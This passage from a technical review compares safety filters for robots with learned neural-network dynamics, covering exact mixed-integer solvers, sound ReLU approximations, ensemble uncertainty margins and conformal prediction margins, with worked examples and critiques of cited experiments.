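| Tuned by search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure is the percentage of tasks in which the problem occurred at least once. The avoidance result in the first row looks especially bad partly because of the starting states Wei and Liu chose. Still, every row used the same solver, so the comparison shows that an exact solver cannot make up for a poor safety index.

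### What an exact solution certifies

Wei and Liu measured the zero violations in a simulation that used the neural networks in place of the vehicle's actual dynamics. After each action, the vehicle moved to the state the network predicted. They did this "to avoid model mismatch", and they warn that the computed actions may be unsafe under the actual dynamics. The result is good evidence that the encoding and the tuned index work for the learned model, but it gives no estimate of how often the original vehicle would have crashed.

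The networks' errors were far larger than the solver's. In a separate test, networks of the three sizes used for tracking had average errors of 0.14 to 0.15 in the vehicle's rates of change. Even over a 0.01-second time step, an error of 0.14 shifts the predicted state by 0.0014, which is more than 100,000 times the optimality gap.

Bigger networks did not eliminate the difference. Adding a second hidden layer of 50 units cut the average error from 0.275 to 0.150 and raised the solving time from 0.03 to 0.34 seconds. Doubling the width of both layers lowered the error only to 0.138 and raised the time to 1.65 seconds, although a network of the same size took 0.84 seconds in the tracking test. Networks with three hidden layers of 100 units or more exceeded the two-second limit that Wei and Liu set for real-time control.

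Exact optimization can make a small model error matter more. When the preferred action is unsafe, the best permitted action usually lies at the limit. In the one-unit example, the filter returns 0.6 and the predicted next state is exactly 1. If the network's prediction is too low by 0.05, the real next state is 1.05, which is over the limit. A less exact solver might by luck have stopped at 0.5 and stayed safe.

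Adding a margin for model error fixes this example. If the real next state can exceed the prediction by at most 0.05, the tightened barrier condition is 0.9 + 0.5z + 0.05 ≤ 1. This requires z ≤ 0.1, so the filter permits u ≤ 0.55 and the real next state cannot exceed 1. The 0.05 bound has to come from outside the program, either from an assumption or from an error estimate, for example from the ensemble and conformal methods discussed later.

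### Bounded error sets

The mixed-integer program in *System-level Safety Guard* (Li, Li et al., 2023) allows for three bounded errors: error in the network's prediction, error in the sensors' reading of the current state, and a small difference between the commanded action and the one the motors carry out. The user specifies each error's maximum size in every coordinate.

Since the network's exact input is no longer known, each hidden unit has a range of possible outputs instead of a single value, and the program must track both ends of that range. It uses three 0/1 variables per unit to indicate whether the pre-activation range is entirely negative, entirely positive, or includes zero. The final layer gives a box of predicted next states, which the program widens by the prediction error. The whole widened box must avoid every obstacle.

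Suppose the motors in the one-unit example can add as much as 0.02 to the commanded action u. The largest pre-activation is then 2(u + 0.02) − 1. With the prediction error of 0.05 still included, the limit on u falls from 0.55 to 0.53.

If the program has a solution and all three bounds hold, the real next state is safe. This result is more useful than Wei and Liu's because it applies to the real machine. It corresponds to a barrier condition with η = 1.

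Li and colleagues also ran the controller on simulated true dynamics instead of the network. In the first test, a robot that could move in any direction crossed a maze. They built the robot's network by hand to match its motion exactly and drew the disturbance from within the assumed range, so the prediction bound held by construction. In the second test, a vehicle drove through a maze using a learned network with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units. Neither hit anything.

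For the vehicle, Li and colleagues set the error bound to the largest error in a dense sample of transitions, which was 2 centimetres in each position coordinate and 1.5 degrees in heading. They had trained the network on the same sample. A network can be less accurate between its training points, and a finite sample can miss the worst case. The bound may be close to correct for a smooth simulated vehicle with three state variables, but the method does not prove it.

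Solving the program took 0.14 seconds on average on a laptop, longer than the vehicle's control period of 0.1 seconds, so even with twelve hidden units it was too slow for real-time use on that computer. Li and colleagues also say they do not guarantee recursive feasibility. Their vehicle has a minimum speed of 2 metres per second and cannot stop, so it could in principle pass the test at every step until it reaches a dead end.

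### Trading exactness for speed

*Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (Hu, Lan and Liu, 2024) removes the 0/1 variables. Its method, BOND, lets each unit's output take any value between the true ReLU and a Bernstein polynomial approximation of it, which never falls below the ReLU because the ReLU is convex. The approximation is sound, meaning that the true output is always among the values it allows.

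For a pre-activation v between −3 and 1, the degree-1 polynomial is the line (v + 3)/4, and the degree-2 polynomial is (v + 3)²/16. At v = 0.2, where the true output is 0.2, these give 0.8 and 0.64. With lines, the problem becomes an ordinary linear or quadratic program. The curves fit more closely but make the problem non-convex again.

This freedom creates a new danger, because the solver may pick whichever output makes an action look safe. Suppose the one-unit network predicted a next state of 1.1 − 0.5z instead. At u = −0.6, the true output is zero and the next state is 1.1, which breaks the limit. But the straight line allows z = 0.2, which gives a predicted next state of exactly 1, so the action looks safe. In a demonstration by Hu and colleagues, a vehicle using BOND with an ordinary safety constraint collided for a similar reason.

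Their remedy is to require that every next state allowed by the approximation be safe. In the original example, the action must then satisfy 0.9 + 0.5(u + 1)/2 ≤ 1, so u ≤ −0.6. The exact encoding permits u ≤ 0.6, so the approximation forbids 60 per cent of the action range even though the network predicts a safe next state for all of those actions. With degree 2, the limit is about −0.11. The approximation forbids so many safe actions because the bounds cover the whole action range. If u were first restricted to values below 0.5, the unit would be inactive and the approximation would forbid no safe actions in that part of the range.

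The stricter constraint leaves fewer permitted actions, so Hu and colleagues tune a new safety index for the worst case. The search took 19.4 hours, compared with 4.57 hours for the ordinary index. With the new index, the vehicle in the demonstration avoided the obstacle. For avoidance tasks with 100 units per hidden layer and a quadratic objective, they report the following times and errors:

| Network | Exact: time (s) | Degree 1: time (s) | Degree 1: error | Degree 2: time (s) | Degree 2: error |
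|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.058 | 0.0085 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 3 layers | 0.338 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.577 | 0.019 |
| 4 layers | 226 | 0.211 | 0.040 | 2.05 | 0.027 |

Hu and colleagues summarize the speedup as 10 to 100 times. In these tests, degree 1 was between 7 and about 1,000 times faster than the exact method. The largest speedup was on the deepest network, where the exact method took almost four minutes per step. Degree 2 was slower than the exact method on the three-layer network.

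The error in the table is the distance between the next state in the solver's solution and the next state in the simulation. For the exact method it was about 10⁻⁹, which is possible only if the simulation again took the next state from the network. Hu and colleagues confirm that they did not consider model mismatch. Their results show the gain in speed, but they do not measure how many safe actions the worst-case constraint blocks.

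BOND also improves on the slope approximation in MIND-SIS. Its error bound depends on the curvature of φ and shrinks with the square of the time step, so a fast enough controller can tolerate the error. But the implementation estimates the worst-case value of φ by sampling, and the largest sampled value can fall below the true maximum, so the check may be unsound even though the approximation of each unit is sound.

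### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several later papers address which states are safe, rather than how to solve for one action. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, divide the safe region into small boxes. Their program repeatedly discards every box from which it can find no action that keeps the vehicle within the remaining boxes, until there are none left to discard. Every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state, so a controller that starts in one always has a permitted action under the network's dynamics.

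They tested this on a lane-keeping task with two state variables and a network of twelve hidden units. The computation started with 1,024 boxes and took 27 rounds. It solved 5,478 mixed-integer programs, which would take about seven minutes at the average solving time. Afterwards, a controller that planned five steps ahead needed 7.4 milliseconds per decision. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a drone with twelve state variables would need about 10¹⁸ boxes at the same resolution. The guarantee again applies to the network, and the paper leaves the network's errors to future work.

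Samanipour and Poonawala (2025), in *Replacing K-infinity Function with Leaky ReLU in Barrier Function Design*, use the piecewise linear structure to construct barrier functions for ReLU-based systems. Their follow-up, *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026), constructs the barrier function on a piecewise linear approximation and then, unlike MIND-SIS, verifies it for the original nonlinear system. If verification finds a counterexample, the method adjusts the uncertainty in that area and tries again. The final guarantee therefore applies to the original system, but verification requires a sufficiently accurate description of that system, which is unavailable when a robot's dynamics are unknown. The simulations cover a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole.

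Another option is to use a ReLU network for the barrier function and data in place of a learned dynamics model. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) obtains guarantees from sampled one-step transitions of the system itself. The method assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the distance between two next states is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the state-action pairs that led to them. This bound allows conclusions about points between the samples, where a learned model could be wrong. The paper's examples are two-dimensional, and the guarantee would be invalid if the assumed bound were too low.

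### Which methods train a policy

MIND-SIS, System-level Safety Guard and BOND compute actions that track a reference and do not train a policy. The controller of Li, Wei and colleagues also tracks a reference. Chung and Kousik (2025) do train a neural network controller in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*. They use mixed-integer programs to produce a training signal that pushes the network's outputs away from unsafe regions. They demonstrate forward invariance on a system with affine dynamics, which are much simpler than a learned ReLU model.

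*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) applies reinforcement learning to ReLU dynamics, but without a barrier condition. The method connects the policy to the dynamics network and repeats the pair for K steps. A verification program then computes boxes that contain every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. Training penalizes the policy when a box overlaps an unsafe region, and gradually increases the horizon K. If one policy cannot cover all the starting states, the method trains separate policies for different groups of them.

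Wu and colleagues verified 80 steps of lane following, 50 steps in three tasks with a vehicle or a two-dimensional drone, and 15 steps for a three-dimensional drone. They could fully verify policies from the five ordinary safe reinforcement learning methods they tested for at most 14 steps. In lane following, the verified policy earned a reward of 214, compared with 383 for the best of the other methods, but the loss was much smaller or absent in most other tasks. The verified policies also had no violations in 500-step tests from ten million sampled starting states. The proof covers only the first K steps, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is a weaker guarantee than forward invariance. It also assumes that the ReLU network is the true transition function.

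One could turn MIND-SIS or BOND into a safety filter for reinforcement learning by keeping the constraints and replacing the tracking objective with the squared distance from the policy's proposed action. At the speeds measured for the three-layer network, solving these problems for a million training steps would take about 94 hours with the exact method and 6 hours with BOND at degree 1.

Updating the model would be a bigger obstacle. Cheng and colleagues refit their Gaussian process after every episode, but the safety indices of MIND-SIS and BOND are tuned to one network. After each update, the search would have to run again to restore the evidence that a permitted action always exists. At 19.4 hours each, the searches for a hundred updates would take about 81 days. A designer could avoid this by freezing the network before training the policy, but then new data would never correct the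 network's errors.

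## Ensemble disagreement and Bayesian neural networks as margins

A single neural network returns a prediction with no indication of its accuracy, so Li and colleagues had to supply their error bound separately. Training several networks on the same data can provide that indication, because their predictions should agree where the data determine the answer and can differ where data are scarce. The spread of the predictions can then serve as a margin, as the standard deviation of a Gaussian process does, and it remains practical to compute with a million data points. However, the networks may agree on a wrong prediction, which would make the margin too small.

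### Where the spread comes from

A deep ensemble is a small group of networks, often five, that start from different random weights and receive the training data in different orders, so they end up with different weights and make somewhat different predictions. An anchored ensemble adds variety by drawing a random set of weights for each network and penalizing the distance between the network's weights and that set during training. Plentiful data outweigh the penalty, but where data are scarce, the random draws still affect the predictions.

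Dropout needs only one network. During training, the program repeatedly switches off a random selection of the units, for example 20 per cent. If it continues to do so at prediction time and runs the same input several times, each run acts as a different ensemble member. This takes little computation, but Ataei and Dhiman (2024) found in *DADEE* that tiny changes in the input could change the estimated variance a lot, because every run switches off a new selection of units. Fixing the selection in advance reduced the problem.

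A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from it gives one ensemble member. Computing the exact distribution is impractical for a large network, so practitioners approximate it. The Laplace approximation trains the network once and fits a normal distribution centered on the trained weights. This distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss. SWAG continues training with large steps and fits a normal distribution to the weights it passes through.

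### Noise and disagreement

Suppose member b of B predicts that the next value of h has mean μ_b and variance σ_b². If the program gives every member equal weight, the combined prediction has mean μ̄, the average of the μ_b, and variance

σ² = (1/B) Σ σ_b² + (1/B) Σ (μ_b − μ̄)².

The first term is the average noise the members predict (the aleatoric part), and the second is their disagreement (the epistemic part). More data should shrink the second term towards zero and bring the first closer to the real noise level. If the members output only a mean, the margin has no first term, so it can vanish even on a bumpy floor that shakes the robot unpredictably.

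There are several ways to turn these predictions into a test:

- The mean prediction, minus a multiple of the standard deviation, must satisfy the barrier condition.
- The most pessimistic member's prediction must satisfy it.
- A fixed fraction of the members, such as four out of five, must predict that the action satisfies it.

Suppose the warehouse robot is 10 metres from the wall and η = 0.25. It may approach at speed u if 8 − u + Δ ≥ 6, where Δ is the floor's effect over the next second. Five networks predict Δ to be −0.1, −0.3, −0.5, −0.7 and −0.9 metres, so the predictions have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.28. The second column below ignores noise. In the third, each network also predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the last two rules subtract twice that from each network's prediction.

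| Rule | Speed limit without noise (m/s) | Speed limit with noise (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus two standard deviations | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Worst member | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Four members out of five | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Without noise, a proposed speed of 1.2 passes only the last rule, and a speed of 1.0 fails only the first. With noise, the second rule becomes stricter than the first, because the worst-member rule adds the full noise margin to the disagreement, whereas the mean rule adds the two variances before taking the square root.

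How the two rules compare also depends on the number of members. In an ensemble of five, no member's mean can be more than two standard deviations from the average, so without noise the first rule is never looser than the second. In an ensemble of ten, one member can be three standard deviations away. Adding members can tighten the worst-member rule but never loosen it.

The fraction rule lets the filter ignore an outlier. If four networks predicted −0.4 and the fifth predicted −0.9, the first two rules would both limit the robot to 1.1 metres per second, but the fraction rule would allow 1.6. The higher limit is a mistake if only the fifth prediction is correct.

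The rules also lead to different optimization problems. If each member's prediction is linear in the action and the noise depends only on the state, the mean rule gives a second-order cone constraint, as it does for a Gaussian process. The worst-member rule gives one linear constraint per member, so an ordinary quadratic program is enough. The fraction rule can make the permitted set non-convex because the ignored members can differ from one action to another, and the solver may then need 0/1 variables to select them.

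### Treating model error as random noise

In *Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems*, Fan, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) used a controller that evaluates the barrier condition with the learned model. It adds the learned mean to the nominal model and treats the learned standard deviation as the strength of random noise that acts on the system at every instant.

Their stochastic barrier condition limits the expected growth of 1/h, which becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set. In one dimension, let r be the predicted rate of change of h and s the strength of the noise. With the form of limit used in their experiments, the condition becomes

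r ≥ s²/h − γh.

The margin is s²/h, so it grows as the system nears the edge. With s = 0.1 and γ = 0.25, the warehouse robot may approach the wall at 0.24 metres per second when h = 1. It must retreat at about 1 metre per second when h = 0.01, and at about 10 metres per second when h = 0.001.

Fan and colleagues claim that a system satisfying the condition stays safe with probability 1. A bound on 1/h shows why. The probability that 1/h reaches a level K within T seconds is at most e^(γT)/(h₀K), where h₀ is the starting value of h. Reaching the edge would require 1/h to exceed every K, so its probability is zero. Fan and colleagues extend an earlier proof of this kind to models that change from time to time, by applying it between consecutive updates.

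The proof assumes that the controller has an exact, invertible model of how its actions affect the system, so it does not cover the heavy car, whose brakes are weaker than the nominal model predicts. It also requires that the program never use slack to relax the barrier condition. If the noise persists near the edge, the required push grows without limit there, beyond what real motors can supply. Strictly, the claim of probability 1 therefore holds only if the motors are unlimited or the noise fades at the edge.

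A more basic assumption is that the learned mean is exact and the noise term accounts for all of the model's error. Noise with s = 0.1 partly cancels out over time and typically displaces the robot by about 0.8 metres in a minute, while a constant error of 0.1 metres per second in the mean displaces it by 6 metres. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their regression "will not be a faithful approximation" of the stochastic system, and leave a more principled method to future work.

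The experiment used a simulated car that tended to drift to the right. A filter that relied on the nominal model violated the constraints. A filter with a fixed worst-case bound was safe but had trouble following the route. The learning controller, which used a dropout network, stayed safe and followed the route well.

A second simulation compared a Gaussian process, a dropout network and a network with Bayesian regression on its last layer. In the second minute, each cut the average tracking error by about 80 per cent relative to no learning. The Gaussian process became too slow beyond 500 data points. On a physical one-fifth-scale car driving over sand and rocks, learning reduced the average error by 44 per cent, and the car stopped for an obstacle placed in its path. The tracking errors measure how well the car followed its route, so they are only indirect evidence for the safety claim.

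### Near the data and away from them

Ataei and Dhiman tested whether the predicted spread was the right size. They fitted small networks to 513 noisy samples of a one-dimensional curve, with gaps in the middle and at both ends. A well-calibrated model's 90 per cent intervals should contain 90 per cent of the test points, and likewise for every other percentage. The calibration error is the root-mean-square difference between the expected and actual percentages, written as fractions. If no interval contained the true value, the error would be about 0.58.

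| Method | Error near the data | Error away from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.544 | 0.474 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 |
| Direct error estimator | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| Gaussian process | 0.069 | 0.152 |

The direct error estimator is a second network trained to predict the squared errors of the first. It did well near the data, where it could learn the noise level from those errors. The ensembles did badly there because their members output only a mean, and with so many samples the members' predictions converged.

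Ataei and Dhiman conclude that methods based on the spread of models do well away from the training data. The table supports this for the anchored ensemble but not for the ordinary ensemble or dropout. DADEE adds an anchored ensemble's variance to a direct estimate of its squared error. It measures the errors on the ensemble's training data, so the estimate would be too small if a network had memorized that data.

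The second test used a simulated wheeled robot that had to circle a couch without hitting it or the walls. The robot learned its dynamics as it drove, and the barrier condition used the learned mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Ataei and Dhiman ran 20 laps for each required probability p. The table gives the failure rate as a percentage of the steps at which a barrier condition was active.

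| Method | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 8.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Anchored ensemble | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Direct error estimator | 21.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| DADEE | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A controller that ignored uncertainty failed at 24.2 per cent of steps. DADEE had the lowest failure rate at three of the five settings, but the anchored ensemble did better at the other two. The evidence that DADEE is safer than the anchored ensemble is weak, because there were only 20 laps and no error bars.

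In the first column, p = 0.5, so the multiplier is zero and no method has an uncertainty margin. The anchored ensemble still failed far less often than the controller that ignored uncertainty, probably because averaging five networks gave a better mean prediction, though luck may also have contributed. The margin seems to help as p rises, but it cannot explain the whole improvement over the baseline.

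The controller was slow, taking 0.41 seconds per control step on a desktop computer. If no action passed the test even after retraining, the program scaled the uncertainty down until one did, which made the margin least reliable when the model's uncertainty was high.

### An ensemble inside the barrier condition

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) keeps Cheng and colleagues' design but replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble, which the program uses to evaluate the barrier condition. Each member is linear in the action and also predicts a noise level for the current state. Narava and colleagues train the ensemble on a million recorded transitions before the policy starts learning, because earlier work found that learning such models during policy training could be unstable.

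The paper's margin leaves out the disagreement between ensemble members. The program averages the members' dynamics and their predicted noise, then uses a multiple of the average noise as the margin. This corresponds to the first term of the variance formula, although the paper describes the result as total uncertainty. In the five-network example, this margin would allow 1.1 metres per second, compared with 0.81 for the full variance. If the robot entered an unfamiliar area where the members disagreed widely, their disagreement would not enlarge the margin.

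The printed formula can also make an action look safer than it would without the margin, because it subtracts the margin from the predicted state before computing h. Cheng and colleagues subtract it from h itself. Suppose the speed limit is 2 metres per second, so h = 2 − v. If the predicted speed is 1.9 and the margin is 0.2, the formula evaluates h at a speed of 1.7 and gets 0.3, whereas h without the margin is 0.1. Narava and colleagues do not state which barrier functions they used, so their code may handle this correctly.

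The question matters because all three test tasks have speed limits. The simulated robots Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah earn more reward for moving faster but incur a cost above a set speed. The baselines were TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, which all constrain expected cost. Over a million training steps and five random seeds, CAPSULE had the fewest violations in Hopper and fewer than the baselines in the other two tasks, with broadly comparable rewards. Narava and colleagues report the violations only in graphs.

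The counts come from evaluation episodes run after each policy update, so they do not measure safety while the policy was exploring. CAPSULE had its million recorded transitions in addition to the online training. The comparison does not include a version without the margin, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the uncertainty estimate.

### An ensemble that adjusts the barrier condition

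*Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) uses an ensemble to help choose γ, which sets how fast h may fall. The barrier condition uses known dynamics, and the ensemble never predicts the next state. A low γ can make a robot slow and overcautious, while a high γ can bring it so close to an obstacle that its motors can no longer satisfy the condition. *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2024) introduced the approach for a wheeled robot.

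At each update, the program tries many candidate values. For each one, four networks predict how close the robot will come to violating its constraints over a short horizon and how long it will move too slowly. The program discards candidates on which the networks disagree too much. It then keeps only those for which every network's predicted risk plus 2.67 standard deviations is below a threshold. Of these, it picks the one with the least predicted slow movement.

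Kim and colleagues set the disagreement threshold with conformal prediction, using 200,000 simulated trajectories per system. The threshold ensures that the program wrongly rejects at most 5 per cent of trajectories that resemble the training data. It does not limit how often four networks agree on a bad candidate.

They ran 1,000 trials per method on each of four simulated vehicles, among 24 to 60 obstacles. The percentages of trials that reached the goal were:

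| Vehicle | Low fixed setting | High fixed setting | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 22.7 | 16.7 | 93.6 |
| Two-dimensional drone | 0.0 | 1.6 | 96.7 |
| Three-dimensional drone | 14.7 | 46.4 | 99.7 |
| Car | 3.6 | 0.0 | 93.4 |

The adaptive method had no collisions in these 4,000 trials, and it ran out of permitted actions in at most 0.6 per cent of trials for any vehicle. The strongest competing method, which optimizes the decay rate inside a planner, reached the goal in 93.1 per cent of trials with the three-dimensional drone but in none with the two-dimensional one. This is strong evidence that adapting γ helps when the dynamics are known. The main comparisons do not include a version without the uncertainty checks, so they do not show how much those checks contribute.

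### An ensemble as a training ground for the filter

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) replace the barrier condition with a linear constraint that a neural network outputs directly. Their filter still moves a proposed action to the nearest one that satisfies the constraint, but the designer supplies no function h, and the filter does not query the dynamics model to check an action in the real environment.

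The model is an ensemble of seven networks, and the filter learns by reinforcement in runs simulated with this model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that is safe and within the region where the networks' predictions roughly agree. Leaving that region ends the simulated run with the same large penalty as a crash. The algorithm then trains the policy with the finished filter in place, adds the new real data to the model's training set, and repeats the process. As the region of agreement grows, the filter can become less restrictive.

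The tasks were moving a cart to a goal while balancing a pole on it, and making a simulated two-legged robot walk without jumping too high or falling. The baselines were a method that learns a filter without an ensemble, a model-based method with no safety mechanism, and PPO-Lagrangian. Over ten random seeds, the new method reduced failures by at least a factor of 100 on both tasks. On the cart task, it failed at most once per seed. On the walking task, its reward was similar to PPO-Lagrangian's but lower than that of the method with no safety mechanism.

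These counts exclude the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 such steps and the walking robot 4 million. The comparison is reasonable because the model-free baselines received the same number of unrecorded steps. However, 4 million unprotected steps would be unacceptable on most real robots. Each training run took about 8 GPU hours for the cart and 24 for the walking robot, partly because the algorithm retrains the filter from scratch in every round.

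### When every member is wrong

Suppose the warehouse robot's data all come from a gentle slope and the floor ahead is much steeper. Five networks predict Δ to be −0.48, −0.49, −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52, a standard deviation of only 0.014, but the true value is −1.5. The true limit is therefore 0.5 metres per second, but the rule that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean allows 1.47, and the other two rules allow slightly more.

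Each member's error has a part that all members share and a part of its own. The shared part cancels when the program subtracts the average prediction, so the spread measures only the individual parts. Adding more networks makes the average steadier but does not reduce the shared error.

Ensemble members share errors because they all have to extrapolate into regions missing from the data, and networks with the same architecture tend to extrapolate in similar ways. ReLU networks, for example, extrapolate linearly far from the data, so all of them can mispredict a floor that curves away. Different starting weights help only if they lead to different extrapolations, which is why anchoring can improve on an ordinary ensemble.

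A missing input causes the same problem even with plentiful data. If the state does not include the weight of the robot's load, every member learns the effect of an average load. The members can then agree while all overestimating how well the robot brakes with a heavy load. Wear after training has a similar effect, because the machine changes but the networks' predictions for the same inputs do not.

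None of these five groups counted how often its networks agreed on an action that turned out to be unsafe. Ataei and Dhiman's ordinary ensemble had fairly close to the worst possible calibration error away from the data, so its spread was far too small there. But its members also ignored noise, so the result does not show how much of the error they shared.

Eisele and colleagues tested more directly whether agreement meant accuracy. For each of five models from one training run on the cart, they compared about 420,000 predictions with the simulator. Wherever the networks agreed closely enough to count as certain, the one-step error was below 0.01. The networks were also accurate in many places where they did not count as certain, so the threshold was cautious. This is encouraging, but the cart has only four state variables, and the test held two of them at zero each time. They did not repeat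 the test on the walking robot, which has 17 state variables and feet that make sudden contact with the ground.

Disagreement is therefore better at flagging where a model may be weak than at bounding its error. Detecting an error that all the models share requires comparing their predictions with what the machine did, which is how conformal methods set their margins.

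## Conformal prediction and worst-case error bounds as margins

A margin can be based on the model's recorded errors instead of the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Conformal prediction sets the margin at a value that most of the recorded errors did not exceed, which assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. A worst-case bound takes the error measured at one state and adds the most that the error could change between that state and the current one. This assumes a known limit on how fast the error can change.

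### A margin from 99 past errors

Split conformal prediction keeps some recorded steps out of the model's training data. For each of these steps, it subtracts the value of h that the robot reached from the model's prediction. It then sorts these errors and uses one of the largest as the margin.

Suppose the warehouse robot has 99 such errors, and its user accepts an error larger than the margin (a miss) on 5 per cent of steps. The five largest errors are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 metres. The margin is the 95th smallest error, 0.40 metres. A new error from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the old ones. It exceeds 0.40 metres only if it ranks among the five largest, which has a probability of 5 per cent. If the model predicts a level floor at 10 metres from the wall, the tightened barrier condition is 8 − u − 0.40 ≥ 6, so the speed limit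 is 1.6 metres per second.

With n errors and an accepted miss rate α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 errors and a miss rate of 1 per cent, k is 99, so the margin is the largest error, 0.90, and the speed limit falls to 1.1. For 0.5 per cent, k is 100, but there is no 100th error, so the margin is infinite and no action passes.

None of this depends on the type of model or the shape of the error distribution, but the 100 errors must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Consecutive steps of one drive usually break this assumption, because a bump that causes one large error often causes another. A program can avoid this by recording only the largest error from each of 99 separate drives. The margin then covers a whole new drive.

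*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses a conformal quantile q of the error in dx/dt rather than the error in h. Its margin is ‖∇h(x)‖q, so the same quantile works for any barrier function.

The miss rate is an average over all conditions, so it can be correct even if the margin fails whenever the robot brakes hard. For example, if the robot braked hard on four of the 99 steps, and those steps gave the four largest errors, a margin of 0.40 is too small for all four.

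### Why a new policy invalidates old errors

The margin affects which actions the filter permits and therefore where the robot goes, which in turn affects the model's errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this circularity can make a conformal filter unsafe.

In their example, the state x is a single number and h = x. The model is dx/dt = u, but the true dynamics are dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so every action pushes x in the opposite direction from the prediction. The policy used to collect the errors always applies a small negative action, −u₀, which moves the system away from the edge, so every recorded run is safe.

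With u₀ = 0.1 and 10-second runs whose starting points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error never exceeds 0.63 in 95 per cent of runs, so the margin is 0.63. With γ = 1, the filter then requires u ≥ 0.63 − x. From any start below 0.63, the required action is positive, so the real system moves towards the edge, and the required action grows as the system gets closer. If the policy still proposes −0.1, about 63 per cent of runs leave the safe set. With a larger margin, even more runs would leave it.

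Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar failure on simulated robots. Their Koopman model adds nonlinear functions of the state as extra variables so that the dynamics become approximately linear. They set the margins to cover 95 per cent of the errors under a data-collection policy, and the margins covered 94 to 96 per cent on new episodes of that policy. Under policies trained by reinforcement learning, coverage fell as low as 3 per cent for drones and 0.2 per cent for HalfCheetah.

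They traced the drone failures to the data. The collection policy added so little random noise to its actions that only about 3 per cent of their variation was independent of the state. The regression therefore could not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state in which the policy usually chose it. In one drone model, the estimated effect of one motor on vertical speed had the wrong sign.

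On a three-dimensional drone task, more noise during data collection raised coverage from 17–52 per cent to 83–98 per cent for the policies least like the collection policy. Keeping the poor model and recalibrating the margins on the new policy's errors also restored coverage, but made the margins 5 to 13 times as large. The motors then had too little power to meet the altitude constraints reliably.

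Low coverage does not always make a robot unsafe. Kushwaha and Biron show that the original barrier condition fails only if the error exceeds the margin plus the amount by which the action exceeded the tightened condition. With a margin of 0.40, the warehouse robot may drive at up to 1.6 metres per second, but if it drives at only 1.0 metres per second, it can tolerate an error of 1.0. Coverage matters most for policies that stay close to the limit, as a policy rewarded for speed is likely to do.

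Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address the circularity by updating the margin in rounds. In each round they collect errors under the current filter, then choose a new margin that allows for a limited increase in error when the filter changes. This preserves a probability of safety across rounds, but it requires a bound on how much a new margin can change the robot's path. Kushwaha and Biron instead freeze the policy after training and test candidate margins on fresh episodes. Their test bounds the probability of an unsafe episode without assumptions about the model, but it does not protect the robot during training.

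### Adjusting the margin after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the exchangeability assumption. Their method replaces the fixed α in the quantile with a working value αₖ, which changes at every step:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + δ(α − eₖ).

Here α is still the target miss rate, δ is a step size, and eₖ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₖ, which enlarges the margin. Each step without a miss raises αₖ slightly, which tends to shrink the margin.

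With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, a miss lowers αₖ by 0.019, and 19 steps without a miss undo the change. If the robot keeps its list of 99 errors fixed, one miss raises the margin from the 95th smallest error to the 97th, or from 0.40 to 0.50 metres. A second miss in a row raises it to 0.90 metres. After a third, αₖ is negative and the margin is infinite.

Gibbs and Candès proved that, for any sequence of data, the fraction of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

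(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + δ)/(δT).

If the robot starts with α₁ = 0.05, it will have between 452 and 548 misses in 10,000 steps, no matter how its policy changes. For the first 100 steps, the same formula gives an upper bound of 53 misses.

This guarantee limits the long-run frequency of misses but not their timing, so all 500 or so could occur when the robot is close to the wall. It also bounds the frequency from below, so a long period without misses shrinks the margin until they return. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods, but these still allow a miss at the single step in which a robot hits a wall.

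Coverage also does not guarantee safety when the margin is infinite. No error can exceed it, so every error counts as covered, but no action satisfies the tightened condition. The robot still has to act, and if it then hits the wall, the collision does not count as a coverage failure.

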